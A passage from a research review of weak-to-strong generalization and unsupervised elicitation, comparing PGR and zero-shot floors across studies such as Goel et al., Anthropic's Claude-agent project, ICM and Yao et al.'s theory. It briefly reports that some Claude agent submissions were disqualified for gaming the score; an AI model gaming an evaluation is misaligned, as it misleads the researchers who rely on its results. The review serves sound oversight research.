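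The teacher's size mattered much more on Yuan and colleagues' four mathematics tests. Their scores allow 28 comparisons between a teacher and an untrained student. The untrained student outscored teachers of 0.5B or 1.5B parameters in 15 of 16 comparisons, but scored lower than teachers of 7B or 14B in all 12. A "weak" supervisor in these papers can therefore be a smaller model that is much better at the task than the untrained student.

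Differences in the models' earlier training explain much of this. The Qwen teachers, unlike their students, had been trained to reason. Yang and colleagues' supervisors had been trained on correct solutions, while Llama 2 70B had only a prompt. In the AIME experiment, both models could reason at length before answering, and the larger one scored 32 points higher. Z is most likely to be above W when the strong model has had the same kind of training as its supervisor, or when the supervisor is tiny.

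A newer base model can also narrow the gap without any such training. Yang and colleagues tried Llama 3 70B on the same two mathematics tests and found that examples in the prompt brought out most of its ability, while finetuning added little or made it worse. They then moved to a harder set of problems, OlympicArena, where Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 11.8% and its ordinarily finetuned 70B student scored 12.5%, a lead of two questions out of 313. They report neither Z nor C for that test. With four weak examples in the prompt, the 70B model scored only 8.6%, so even the newer model did worse than its supervisor on these harder problems when prompted this way.

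The task can affect the strong model's zero-shot score as much as the model does. Llama 2 70B, which solved few GSM8K problems zero-shot, picked the right option for 85.9% of the ARC science questions in Hase and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can score a multiple-choice question without a written reply, but a mathematics problem requires written working in a form that the grader can read. Low values of Z in these papers come mostly from tasks that need written working, and some of these values probably reflect the prompt more than the model.

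These are only six papers, and their researchers chose the tasks and models for other reasons, so the results can't show how often Z is above W in general. The complete sets of four scores all come from mathematics and strong models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The OpenAI team found its highest PGRs on yes-or-no language tasks with a very large student and a tiny supervisor. For that setting, the only evidence here on Z is a graph of averages, which suggests a substantial head start.

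## Whether the supervision caused the gain

A strong model that beats its weak supervisor may have learned something new from the supervisor's labels, the labels may have elicited knowledge it already had, or it may have scored just as well without them. Comparing S with Z gives some evidence about whether the model needed the labels, but it can't distinguish new knowledge from elicitation or show whether training without any supervisor would have raised the score as much.

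### When supervisor and student make different mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. They suggested that the gain could come from "complementary knowledge", meaning differences in what the two models have learned. If the supervisor and the student make mistakes on different questions, the labels contain some information that the student lacks.

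They used EleutherAI's code, the confidence loss and 15 of the yes-or-no language datasets from the OpenAI experiments. Each of four weak models (1 to 3 billion parameters) supervised each of three strong models (7 to 9 billion), which makes 12 pairs and, across the 15 datasets, 180 training runs.

Goel and colleagues defined the gain as the student's accuracy after training on weak labels minus its initial accuracy. They measured initial accuracy by training a classifier head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal features into a yes or no, so it isn't a zero-shot score. They don't say which labels they used to train the head. If the labels were correct, the initial accuracy includes help that a weak-to-strong student should not have. If the labels came from the weak supervisor, the initial accuracy already includes part of the supervisor's contribution.

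These are the averages over all 180 runs:

| | Accuracy | Gain over the initial student |
|---|---|---|
| Initial strong student | 75.1% | – |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2% | +14.1 |

Training on weak labels closed 7.4 of the 11.2 points between the student's initial score and the ceiling, or 66%. Measured from the supervisor's score, it closed 3.3 of 7.1 points, or 46%. The first percentage is higher because it includes the 4.1 points the student would have gained by copying the supervisor perfectly.

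To test their explanation, the researchers needed to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

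If the two 90% models agreed on 91% of yes-or-no questions, CAPA would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer, not only their final choices.)

Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. However, a student that starts out much less accurate than its supervisor also has more to gain from it. After they controlled for this accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation in gain.

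That is weaker support than the first figure suggests, and it is less certain than the number of runs implies. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so the 180 runs may be closer to 15 independent observations. With only 15, a correlation of −0.35 would not be statistically significant. The researchers also say that they have shown only a correlation. To show a cause, they would have to make a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do well.

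### The supervisors that made students worse

Goel and colleagues originally tested three more weak supervisors: SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. On some tasks these supervisors were less accurate than the initial student, and training on their labels lowered the student's accuracy. They then removed all three from the analysis and disclosed this in an appendix.

Removing these runs probably raised the average gain. If the three supervisors had been tested on the same 15 datasets, 135 of the 315 runs would have been removed. If those runs had an average gain of zero, the overall average would be 4.2 points instead of 7.4. The true figure could be higher, since the gain was negative only on some tasks. The removal also helps explain why the weak supervisor beat the initial student, on average, on each of the 15 datasets.

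So the 7.4 points come from runs in which the supervisor was usually better than the student at the start. The removed runs would have been more informative about whether people can usefully supervise a model that is already better than they are.

A less accurate supervisor doesn't always do harm, though. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports results on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, for teachers that scored well below their students. S is the score after ordinary training on the teacher's labels. The published recovery is measured from the student's score before finetuning, as SGR is.

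| Teacher | Student | W | Student before finetuning | S | C | PGR (recomputed) | Published recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | OLMo2 7B | 38.5 | 51.7 | 61.2 | 62.5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| OLMo2 1B | OLMo2 13B | 38.5 | 62.2 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | 43.6 | 53.1 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | 43.6 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 64.8 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
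| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | 43.6 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | 43.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

All six students improved by 5 to 16 points after training on labels from a teacher at least 9 points worse than they were. The different starting points may explain the contrast with the removed runs. A student that hasn't been finetuned may lose points just because it hasn't learned how to give its answer, which a student with a trained classifier head has already done.

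Training another copy of the 0.6B model on the 0.6B teacher's labels raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.6%. The teacher can't have had knowledge that the student lacked, so finetuning can evidently add 9 points on this task without a more knowledgeable supervisor. This is a reason to train strong models on their own zero-shot labels as a control.

### Whose knowledge the student used

Goel and colleagues also tried to separate elicitation from complementary knowledge directly. They finetuned the strong model on correct labels and treated the result as showing everything that elicitation could bring out. They divided the test questions into four groups, by whether this model, the weak supervisor, both or neither answered correctly, and measured how often the weak-to-strong student was right in each group.

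The shares of questions below are calculated from the average accuracies above, so they are approximate.

| Ceiling model | Weak supervisor | Share of questions | Student's accuracy | Source of the right answers, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% | Either model's knowledge, or both |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 71.9% | Elicitation |
| Wrong | Right | 3% | 42.2% | Complementary knowledge |
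| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% | Mostly chance |

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have scored 0% in the second row and 100% in the third. A student that behaved exactly like the ceiling model would have scored 100% and 0%. The real student's scores were in between, but closer to the ceiling model's.

The 42.2% may give an exaggerated idea of how much the student learned from its supervisor, because it applies to only about 3% of the questions. It accounts for roughly 1.2 points of the student's accuracy, while the right answers in the elicitation group account for about 7.2 points.

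Some of that 1.2 is probably luck as well. Goel and colleagues found that training a model on a different random half of the data changes about one prediction in ten, and they use this to explain the 12% in the last row. The same must happen in the third row, perhaps more often, because questions on which two models disagree are likely to be close calls. So their claim that the student's right answers in this group can only come from the supervisor's knowledge is too strong. A second ceiling model, trained on the other half of the data, would show how many of these questions such a model gets right without the supervisor.

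The results on the training questions are better evidence that the student learned from the supervisor. The student was right on 56% of these questions in the elicitation group and 59% in the complementary group, so it followed the supervisor about as often as its own knowledge. On new questions, it relied on what it already knew.

The elicitation figure has a different problem, because the published split doesn't include the initial student's accuracy in each group. Suppose the trained student correctly answers 72 of 100 questions that the supervisor gets wrong and the ceiling model gets right. If the initial student was already right on 65 of the 100, the weak labels added 7 right answers, but if it was right on 40, they added 32. The split therefore shows whose knowledge the student probably used, but not whether it needed the labels to use that knowledge.

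### Counting the Claude agents' gains from the zero-shot prompt

In Anthropic's project with the Claude agents, the weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The three tasks were predicting which of two chat answers people preferred, judging whether a math solution was correct, and judging whether code was correct. The tests mixed familiar kinds of questions with less familiar ones. On the coding task, for example, the models trained on easy and medium problems, and part of the test used harder ones.

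Wen and colleagues explicitly allowed methods that draw out the strong model's abilities without relying on the weak labels. One of the four earlier methods that they tuned by hand was unsupervised elicitation based on zero-shot answers. A high PGR in this project therefore means that the training method worked well, but not necessarily that it made good use of the weak supervisor.

The agents developed their methods on chat preferences. Anthropic then applied their best method to the other two tasks, mathematics and code, allowing changes only to its settings. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so their 0.97 on chat preferences is the best of many attempts on the same questions, even excluding the entries that Anthropic disqualified for gaming the score. The results on mathematics and code are probably a fairer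 guide.

The zero-shot prompt's PGR on each dataset appears in a chart, and the text gives no figures for it. A reader can still recalculate the gains for a range of possible values of z, the prompted model's PGR:

| Method and task | PGR | SGR if z = −0.2 | SGR if z = 0.2 | SGR if z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-tuned method, chat | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.54 |
| Agents' best method, chat | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
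| Agents' best method, mathematics | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Agents' second-best method, mathematics | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Agents' best method, code | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.34 | −0.06 |

Most baselines had a PGR around 0.2. If the zero-shot prompt did too, the human-tuned methods added almost nothing to it on chat preferences, while the agents' best method still closed nearly the whole gap. On code, the result depends much more on the floor. The strong model's zero-shot predictions were weaker on code, so z was probably towards the low end there, which would favour the agents' method.

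### What the agents' methods took from the weak labels

Even an SGR of 0.96 wouldn't show that the supervision caused the gain. It would show that the student did far better than the prompted model, and some of the agents' methods relied heavily on signals that need no supervisor. Wen and colleagues describe several methods with their PGRs on chat preferences, including these four:

| Method | PGR | Use of the weak labels | What comes from the strong model |
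|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Orienting a probe, weighting examples, a first round of training | A probe for truth, and consistency when the two answers change places |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | One of two sources for corrected labels | Its zero-shot preferences |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Training targets | Whether examples it represents in similar ways have the same weak label |
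| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Training targets, starting with the most confident half | No separate signal |

The method in the top row starts with a probe trained by CCS, a technique that uses no labels. CCS looks for a direction in the strong model's internal features that gives consistent answers when the two candidate answers are swapped. Without labels, this training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the agent's method picks the end that agrees with the weak labels more than half the time.

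For that step, the supervisor contributes one bit of information. It could be wrong on 40% of the questions and still choose the correct end. The method then uses the weak labels more fully in a first round of training. A final stage uses no labels and rewards the student for being confident and consistent. The PGR of 0.93 doesn't show how much each stage contributed. To find out, a researcher could keep the one bit and remove every other use of the labels.

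The MDL curriculum, by contrast, is evidence that the supervision caused the gain. It trains the student on the half of the weak labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It uses no zero-shot answers and no probe, yet its PGR is about three times the human-tuned result. The student may still have used knowledge from pretraining, but the weak labels elicited it.

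### How EM posterior uses the base model's predictions

EM posterior treats the strong model's zero-shot answers and the supervisor's labels as two unreliable witnesses, and estimates the correct label from both. "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values, here the correct labels, and refitting the model that produced the estimates. It works like this:

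1. The untrained strong model chooses between answers A and B under several prompts, with the answers in both orders. Three prompts and two orders give six measurements of how strongly it prefers one answer.
2. For each question, the method records the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
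3. The method uses these features to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on questions of each kind. It has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels, given the strong model's preferences.
4. Bayes' rule combines the two sources into a probability that A is the better answer. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the result stays close to the strong model's own preference.
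5. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then replace the untrained model's, and the method re-estimates the supervisor's errors and the labels. It does this twice.

A simplified calculation shows what step 4 can do. Suppose that the supervisor is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question:

| Strong model's probability for A | Supervisor's label | Combined probability for A |
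|---|---|---|
| 80% | B | 73% |
| 52% | B | 42% |
| 20% | A | 27% |

In the top row, the strong model's prediction outweighs the supervisor's label, so the student trains on a label that favours A. If A is correct, the method has corrected a wrong label. In the middle row, the strong model's prediction is close to even, so the supervisor's label stands. The strong model's prediction outweighs the supervisor's label again in the bottom row, but if A is correct there, the method has replaced a correct label with a wrong one. Later rounds may reinforce this mistake because they use predictions from a student that trained on it.

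This explains why such a method could work on mathematics and fail on code. Wen and colleagues don't name the second method they applied to those tasks, but its reliance on zero-shot predictions fits EM posterior better than the other methods they describe. The fit is imperfect, because Anthropic calls the method the agents' second best, and EM posterior's 0.78 is well below the CCS method's 0.93. If the strong model's preferences are usually right, as they seem to have been on mathematics, they correct more labels than they spoil. On code they were much less reliable. Faint preferences would leave the weak labels almost unchanged, so the harm on code suggests that the strong model was often wrong with some confidence.

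The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 probably failed harmlessly, with the base model's faint preferences leaving most labels unchanged, as in the middle row of the table. Anthropic's announcement says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies that method as EM posterior. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the method that produced the 0.97 would have done on Claude Sonnet 4.

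EM posterior's results are hard to credit to either the strong model or the weak supervisor, because the weak label may decide the outcome on questions where the strong model is unsure and make no difference where it is confident. A researcher could measure the supervisor's contribution by rerunning the whole procedure with the weak labels shuffled, so that they carry no information about particular questions.

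### What theorists have proved about pretraining

Yao and colleagues prove results about a much simpler student. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the correct answer depends only on how far the input lies along one hidden direction, v*. Learning the task means finding v*. The weak supervisor uses a somewhat different direction, so its labels are informative but contain systematic errors.

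They model pretraining as principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. This helps only if that direction is close to v*, so they assume that the main pattern in the pretraining data is relevant to the later task.

The first result, adapted from earlier work, concerns a student without pretraining. If the task has no linear or quadratic trend and the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, a student that starts in a random direction makes essentially no progress when d is large, even if all its labels are correct. The strong ceiling then falls below the weak supervisor, so weak labels cannot bring the student above the supervisor.

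With pretraining, the student starts in a region around v*. Inside it, the weak labels push the student towards v* overall, as long as it is far enough away for the push to outweigh the supervisor's bias. If D is the distance between the student's direction and v*, the inequality is:

(gradient on the weak labels) · (student's direction − v*) ≥ μD² − φD

Here μ measures how strongly training on correct labels would move the student towards v*, and φ is an upper limit on the bias the supervisor adds. The right-hand side is positive when D is greater than φ/μ. Yao and colleagues use this to prove that a pretrained student very probably stays in the region throughout training. They also use it to prove that the upper limit on the student's expected squared distance from v* falls towards 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ². The first term depends on the step size δ and the noise G in individual updates, and the second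 on the supervisor's bias. The proof also requires a clear enough pattern in the pretraining data, a small enough bias and small training steps.

Yao and colleagues define success as beating the supervisor, and their theorem is less informative about whether the labels helped. If the supervisor's direction lies outside the region, the theorem implies that the student ends up closer to v* than the supervisor does, but the assumptions already place the student inside the region before it trains on any weak labels. The only thing the student definitely needed the labels for was choosing between the two ends of the direction that pretraining found, since principal component analysis can't distinguish them. The CCS probe gets the same single bit from its supervisor.

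If the supervisor lies inside the region, the theorem can't show that the student beats it, though the student may still do so. A student in exactly the supervisor's direction fits the weak labels perfectly, so the gradient there is zero. Putting zero into the inequality gives D ≤ φ/μ for the supervisor, so its squared distance is at most φ²/μ². The limit proved for the student is always at least twice that value.

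The simulations give more direct evidence that weak labels can help. Students whose starting direction was within about 45 degrees of v* quickly improved until they beat the supervisor, then drifted back towards its level with very long training. A student with a poor starting direction never caught up. For three example functions, Yao and colleagues could prove a radius of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for this favourable region, but in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

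They then tested real language models, using 154 versions of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B saved during pretraining. Smaller models supervised them on judging which chatbot answers were more helpful or harmless. Roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to beat the supervisor. Later versions did, and their scores eventually levelled off and fluctuated. Because the supervisor stayed the same, the improvement must have come from pretraining. Pretraining could have made the students better at learning from weak labels, or it could have improved the answers they would have given without those labels. A comparison with the supervisor can't separate these effects.

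The other 2026 theory paper, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoids that ambiguity. Its student has no advantage from pretraining, so any improvement over its teacher must come from how it fits the teacher's labels. Yao and colleagues accept that students can surpass their supervisors without pretraining under particular assumptions. Their claim that pretraining is essential concerns language models, and their theoretical results about it apply to tasks that are too hard to learn from a random start with the labels available.

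## Which unsupervised score should be the floor, and when it fails

Prompting is the simplest way to get an unsupervised score, but a model can also train on labels it produces itself, which may raise its accuracy a lot without any supervisor. On one mathematics task, the same base model scored 48% with a carefully written prompt and 77% after training on its own labels. If a weak supervisor's student scored 74% on that task, it would be 26 points above the prompting floor but 3 points below the self-training floor.

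### Six ways to score a model without supervision

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) reported both figures in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had base versions of Llama 3.1 judge whether claims were true or false, using four datasets:

- GSM8K: whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem is correct
- TruthfulQA: whether an answer is true, for questions that invite common misconceptions
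- Alpaca: which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless
- Gender: which of two blog posts a man wrote

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tried simpler methods on the same data to find out which parts of the earlier method mattered. The two studies cover six ways of getting an unsupervised score:

| Method | Procedure |
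|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Show the model a claim and compare the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False" |
| Better prompt | Do the same with a prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant |
| Random examples | Put a few claims in the prompt, labelling half of them true and half false at random |
| Bootstrapping | Get zero-shot labels for some claims, use 8 of them as examples to label more claims, then use 128 of those as examples for the test |
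| Finetuning on its own labels | Have the model label 512 claims, finetune it on them, let the updated model label the next 512, and make three passes through the data |
| Internal coherence maximization (ICM) | Search for a set of labels that fit together, then use them as examples or training data |

All of these methods need some human input. Someone has to write the prompt, and labelling half of the examples true assumes that about half of the claims are true. The researchers could also add rules of logic, such as that two solutions to the same problem can't both be right if they give different answers. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed an iterative method that needs no correct labels.

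### How ICM finds its labels

ICM gives a whole set of labels one score:

U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each claim, the prompt contains that claim and the other claims with their labels, and P is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the correct labels under the labelling being scored. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90%, P is about −0.4, and at 60% it is about −2.0. Labels that follow a concept the model has learned, such as whether the arithmetic is right, should be easy to predict from each other.

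Calling every claim true also makes the labels very predictable, so the score includes a term, I, that counts contradictions between labels. α sets how much predictability matters compared with contradictions. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules on Alpaca, the search almost always ended with the same label for every example.

The search works like this:

1. Choose a few claims, often eight, and label them at random.
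2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the existing labels.
3. Fix any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/T).
5. Repeat, lowering the "temperature" T and sometimes revisiting old labels.

T starts at 10, so the search accepts a change that lowers U by 2 about 82% of the time at first, but only about 21% after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps it escape a poor set of starting labels. In a test with a smaller model on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

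Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why this can work in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its log probability when a model gives them one after another, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. ICM optimises a close relative of this quantity, and bootstrapping approximates it. They argue that pretraining supplies the missing supervision, and that the methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations are close to the true distribution of correct answers. Their main theorem assumes some correct labels are also available, and their explanation of the case with none rests partly on a conjecture.

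These are the accuracies that Wen and colleagues reported, in per cent:

| Task | Zero-shot, better prompt | CCS probe | ICM | Trained on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The supplied labels were correct for the first two tasks. For Alpaca, each label was one human annotator's judgement, while each test answer was the majority judgement of four annotators. Using 65.5% as the ceiling would put it below the ICM floor, making SGR meaningless.

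On GSM8K, the hypothetical student that scores 74% has an SGR of 0.86 measured from the zero-shot score, 0.63 from the CCS probe and −2.7 from ICM. The last figure is extreme because ICM leaves a gap of only 1.1 points.

The CCS scores also relied partly on correct answers. Wen and colleagues reported the best result across the model's layers and the probe's two possible directions, and identifying the best result requires grading them. This makes the scores slightly too high for an unsupervised floor.

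ICM may also be hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code with settings that Wen's team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Someone with the correct answers could stop the search at its peak, but an unsupervised method doesn't have them. But one of Wen's coauthors replicated the findings on a Claude model with separate code, and Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei found that ICM beat every pretrained and chatbot baseline they tried on moral judgements.

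### What random labels can recover

Random labels contain no information about which claims are true. Shrivastava and colleagues still found that prompting with randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Starting the finetuning procedure with random labels recovered 62% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a model finetuned on correct labels.

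On GSM8K, prompting with four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy about 10 points above the zero-shot score, to roughly 61%. Prompting with 16 correctly labeled examples raised it about 17 points, to about 68%. So about 10 of those 17 points required no information about which solutions were right. On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labeled example came within one point of prompting with correct labels.

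A weak supervisor's labels would very probably have produced much of the same gain. If a student scored 62% on GSM8K with weak labels in its prompt, it would be 11 points above its zero-shot score but only one point above the same model's score with random labels. The one-point gain is better evidence that the supervisor's labels contained useful information.

The researchers compared only the probabilities of "True" and "False", so they could easily read the model's answers without giving it examples. Random examples must therefore have done more than teach the model the answer format. They may have made the task clearer or corrected a general preference for one of the two words.

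This also weakens Wen and colleagues' evidence against pretraining leakage, which was that Llama's zero-shot scores were near chance. If a few random labels can add 10 points, a model can score low zero-shot despite having a lot of ability, and presumably despite having memorised the test answers too.

Shrivastava and colleagues recovered more of the gap by combining bootstrapping with the consistency rules, which they applied to the training claims between rounds. The combination recovered 83% to 100% with prompting and 91% to 99% with finetuning. Bootstrapping was also faster, taking about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples, while ICM took hours to label 256 with the same 70-billion-parameter model.

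The TruthfulQA results are less trustworthy than the others because the consistency rule for that dataset used the correct labels. It required all the true answers to a question to share one label and all the false ones to share the other. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg appear as answers with the same correct label. A model that knows London is a capital could label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. Shrivastava and colleagues kept this rule to compare their results with the earlier ones, but warned that it leaks information about the correct labels.

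### A trailing space and a ten-point difference

The earlier prompts had ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, usually attaches a space to the beginning of the next word, so a prompt that ends in a space is unusual, except before numbers. The model continued "The capital of France is" with Paris, but when the prompt had a space at the end, it continued with a distance from Spain.

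Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random examples by more.

The Gender dataset shows how much can depend on details like this:

| Study | Zero-shot | Many correct examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (2025) | about 65% | about 80% | about 15 points |
| Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) | about 75% | about 78% | about 3 points |

Shrivastava and colleagues don't know why their zero-shot score was 10 points higher, but suspect the prompt's format was part of the reason. Both teams used the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so a more capable strong model is unlikely to explain the difference. A student that scored 74% would have an SGR of 0.60 by the earlier figures and −0.33 by the later ones.

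Random examples made accuracy on Gender significantly worse than zero-shot, so the 53% to 93% range can't include this dataset. A method that seems more elaborate than a plain prompt can therefore give a lower floor, and someone without correct answers wouldn't know. One round of bootstrapping, however, was enough to match prompting with correct labels.

### What trivially easy examples can show

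Two years earlier, Hase and colleagues had tried to separate learning the task from learning its format by keeping the labels correct and making the questions trivial. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions to match the format of MMLU and 40 yes-or-no questions to match StrategyQA. One asked which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow, and another asked whether the sky is green when it's sunny.

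Hase and colleagues put 10 multiple-choice questions or 8 yes-or-no questions in the prompt, then tested Llama 2 70B and Mixtral on hard questions. The models' accuracy depended on which examples they had seen, even though the trivial, easy and hard examples all had the same format. In three of four comparisons, the best set of real examples led to significantly higher accuracy than the other sets. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had learned more than the format.

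That seems right, but it doesn't contradict the results with random labels, because each test removes something different:

| Examples in the prompt | Format | Questions from the real task | Labels that carry information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (Hase and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random labels (Shrivastava and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |

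If real examples beat trivial ones, something in them besides the format must have helped. It could be the labels, or the subject or style of the questions. A prompt full of college physics questions may help a model with college physics even if the answers are wrong. The random-label experiment supports this possibility, since its examples include real questions and still help a lot.

If correct labels beat random ones, the information in the labels must have helped. We can't tell from the difference whether the labels taught the model something new or only clarified which of its existing concepts to use. The result also applies only to the task and number of examples that the researchers tested. For instance, finetuning on thousands of random labels could seriously damage the model's performance.

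Hase and colleagues found an odd result on StrategyQA that fits neither explanation well. Llama 2 70B didn't generalise at all from hard examples with correct labels. In that case, even good supervision on the right kind of question didn't beat a prompt with no supervision, so more information in the prompt doesn't always raise the score.

To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would have to test the same model on the same questions under four conditions: no examples, trivial examples, real questions with random labels, and real questions with correct labels. A weak-to-strong experiment could add a fifth condition with the weak supervisor's labels. The difference in score between random and weak labels would show how much the supervisor's judgement contributed.

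### Choosing between the floors

The highest available unsupervised score is a fair floor when the goal is to choose the best way to train a model. If a model can reach 77% without supervision but only 74% when trained by a weak supervisor, the supervisor doesn't seem to have been much use.

As with prompts, researchers can identify the best method only by grading all of them against correct answers. Random examples would work well on GSM8K but poorly on Gender. Researchers would get a fairer floor by choosing a procedure before they see the results, such as two rounds of bootstrapping with a stated number of examples.

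ICM is also a training method, so beating it is different from improving on the model's starting point. A student that goes from 48% to 74% after training on weak labels has improved a great deal, even if ICM reaches 77%. But the ICM result does show that the improvement didn't require a supervisor.

The best floor for testing whether the weak labels themselves helped is probably the control that the SocialIQA results suggested, a copy of the strong model trained on its own labels. The copy's training should match the student's. If the student trains on 2,000 weak labels for three passes, the copy should train on 2,000 of its own labels for three passes. Any gain from practising the format, or from training in general, then raises both scores.

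Shrivastava and colleagues came close to running this control. They finetuned models on zero-shot labels after correcting contradictions, and the results almost matched finetuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, though not for TruthfulQA. A perfect supervisor would have added very little on the first two tasks, so they are poor tests of how much an imperfect one helps. The researchers wrote that closing most of the gap on such datasets is "not a very high bar".

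However, they trained on only about 2,000 examples. When they used about 30,000, finetuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca. In most cases the unsupervised methods didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes. Larger training runs on correct labels probably teach the model something new, which its own labels can't do. If the ceiling rises by 10 points while the floor stays the same, a weak supervisor has much more room to be useful.

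The zero-shot prompt used as a baseline for the Claude agents seems to be the one with which Llama often did no better than guessing in the 2025 experiments. Wen and colleagues also hand-tuned a method based on zero-shot answers, which is closer to the matched control than the prompt alone is.

### Poems about the sun

Every unsupervised method depends on the model having some idea of what people want. To show this, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the better one. They prompted Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

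Llama can recognise the word "sun", but it had no reason to think the word mattered. Even a mediocre supervisor could have given it one, because labels that favour the sun poem 60% of the time point to the right rule. If a student then scored 90%, its whole gain over the 50% floor would be due to supervision, and the measure would be working correctly.

But someone could have told the model to prefer poems about the sun, and that would presumably have solved the task. The floor was at chance because the prompt left out what people wanted. When people can put their preference into words, the fair floor is the model's score with a prompt that includes it.

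On the Gender task, the model already had the relevant concept and applied it better than people did. Five annotators had an accuracy of 60%, estimated from 100 pairs of blog posts, while ICM reached about 80%, the same as prompting with correct labels. With 100 pairs, the human figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the model is clearly ahead, though the size of its lead is uncertain. Wen and colleagues also prompted the model with 48 human-labelled examples, but only 53.8% of the labels were correct, and the prompt did not bring out the model's full ability.

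With the later zero-shot score of 75%, prompting alone achieves most of this lead, without a search for coherent labels. If the annotators are the weak supervisor, so that W is 60%, and the later study's 78% is the ceiling, the prompted model has a PGR of (75 − 60)/(78 − 60), or about 0.83, before any training.

Human labels can still contain information that unsupervised methods miss. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, using either ICM labels or the human labels from Anthropic's production training. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ICM labels did slightly better. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the human labels did better on average. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%.

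### Stress tests with misleading features

The standard datasets are convenient for unsupervised methods because they have about as many true claims as false ones, every claim has a definite answer, and nothing in the text stands out more than whether the claim is true. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these conveniences and found that no method was reliable on all three resulting problems.

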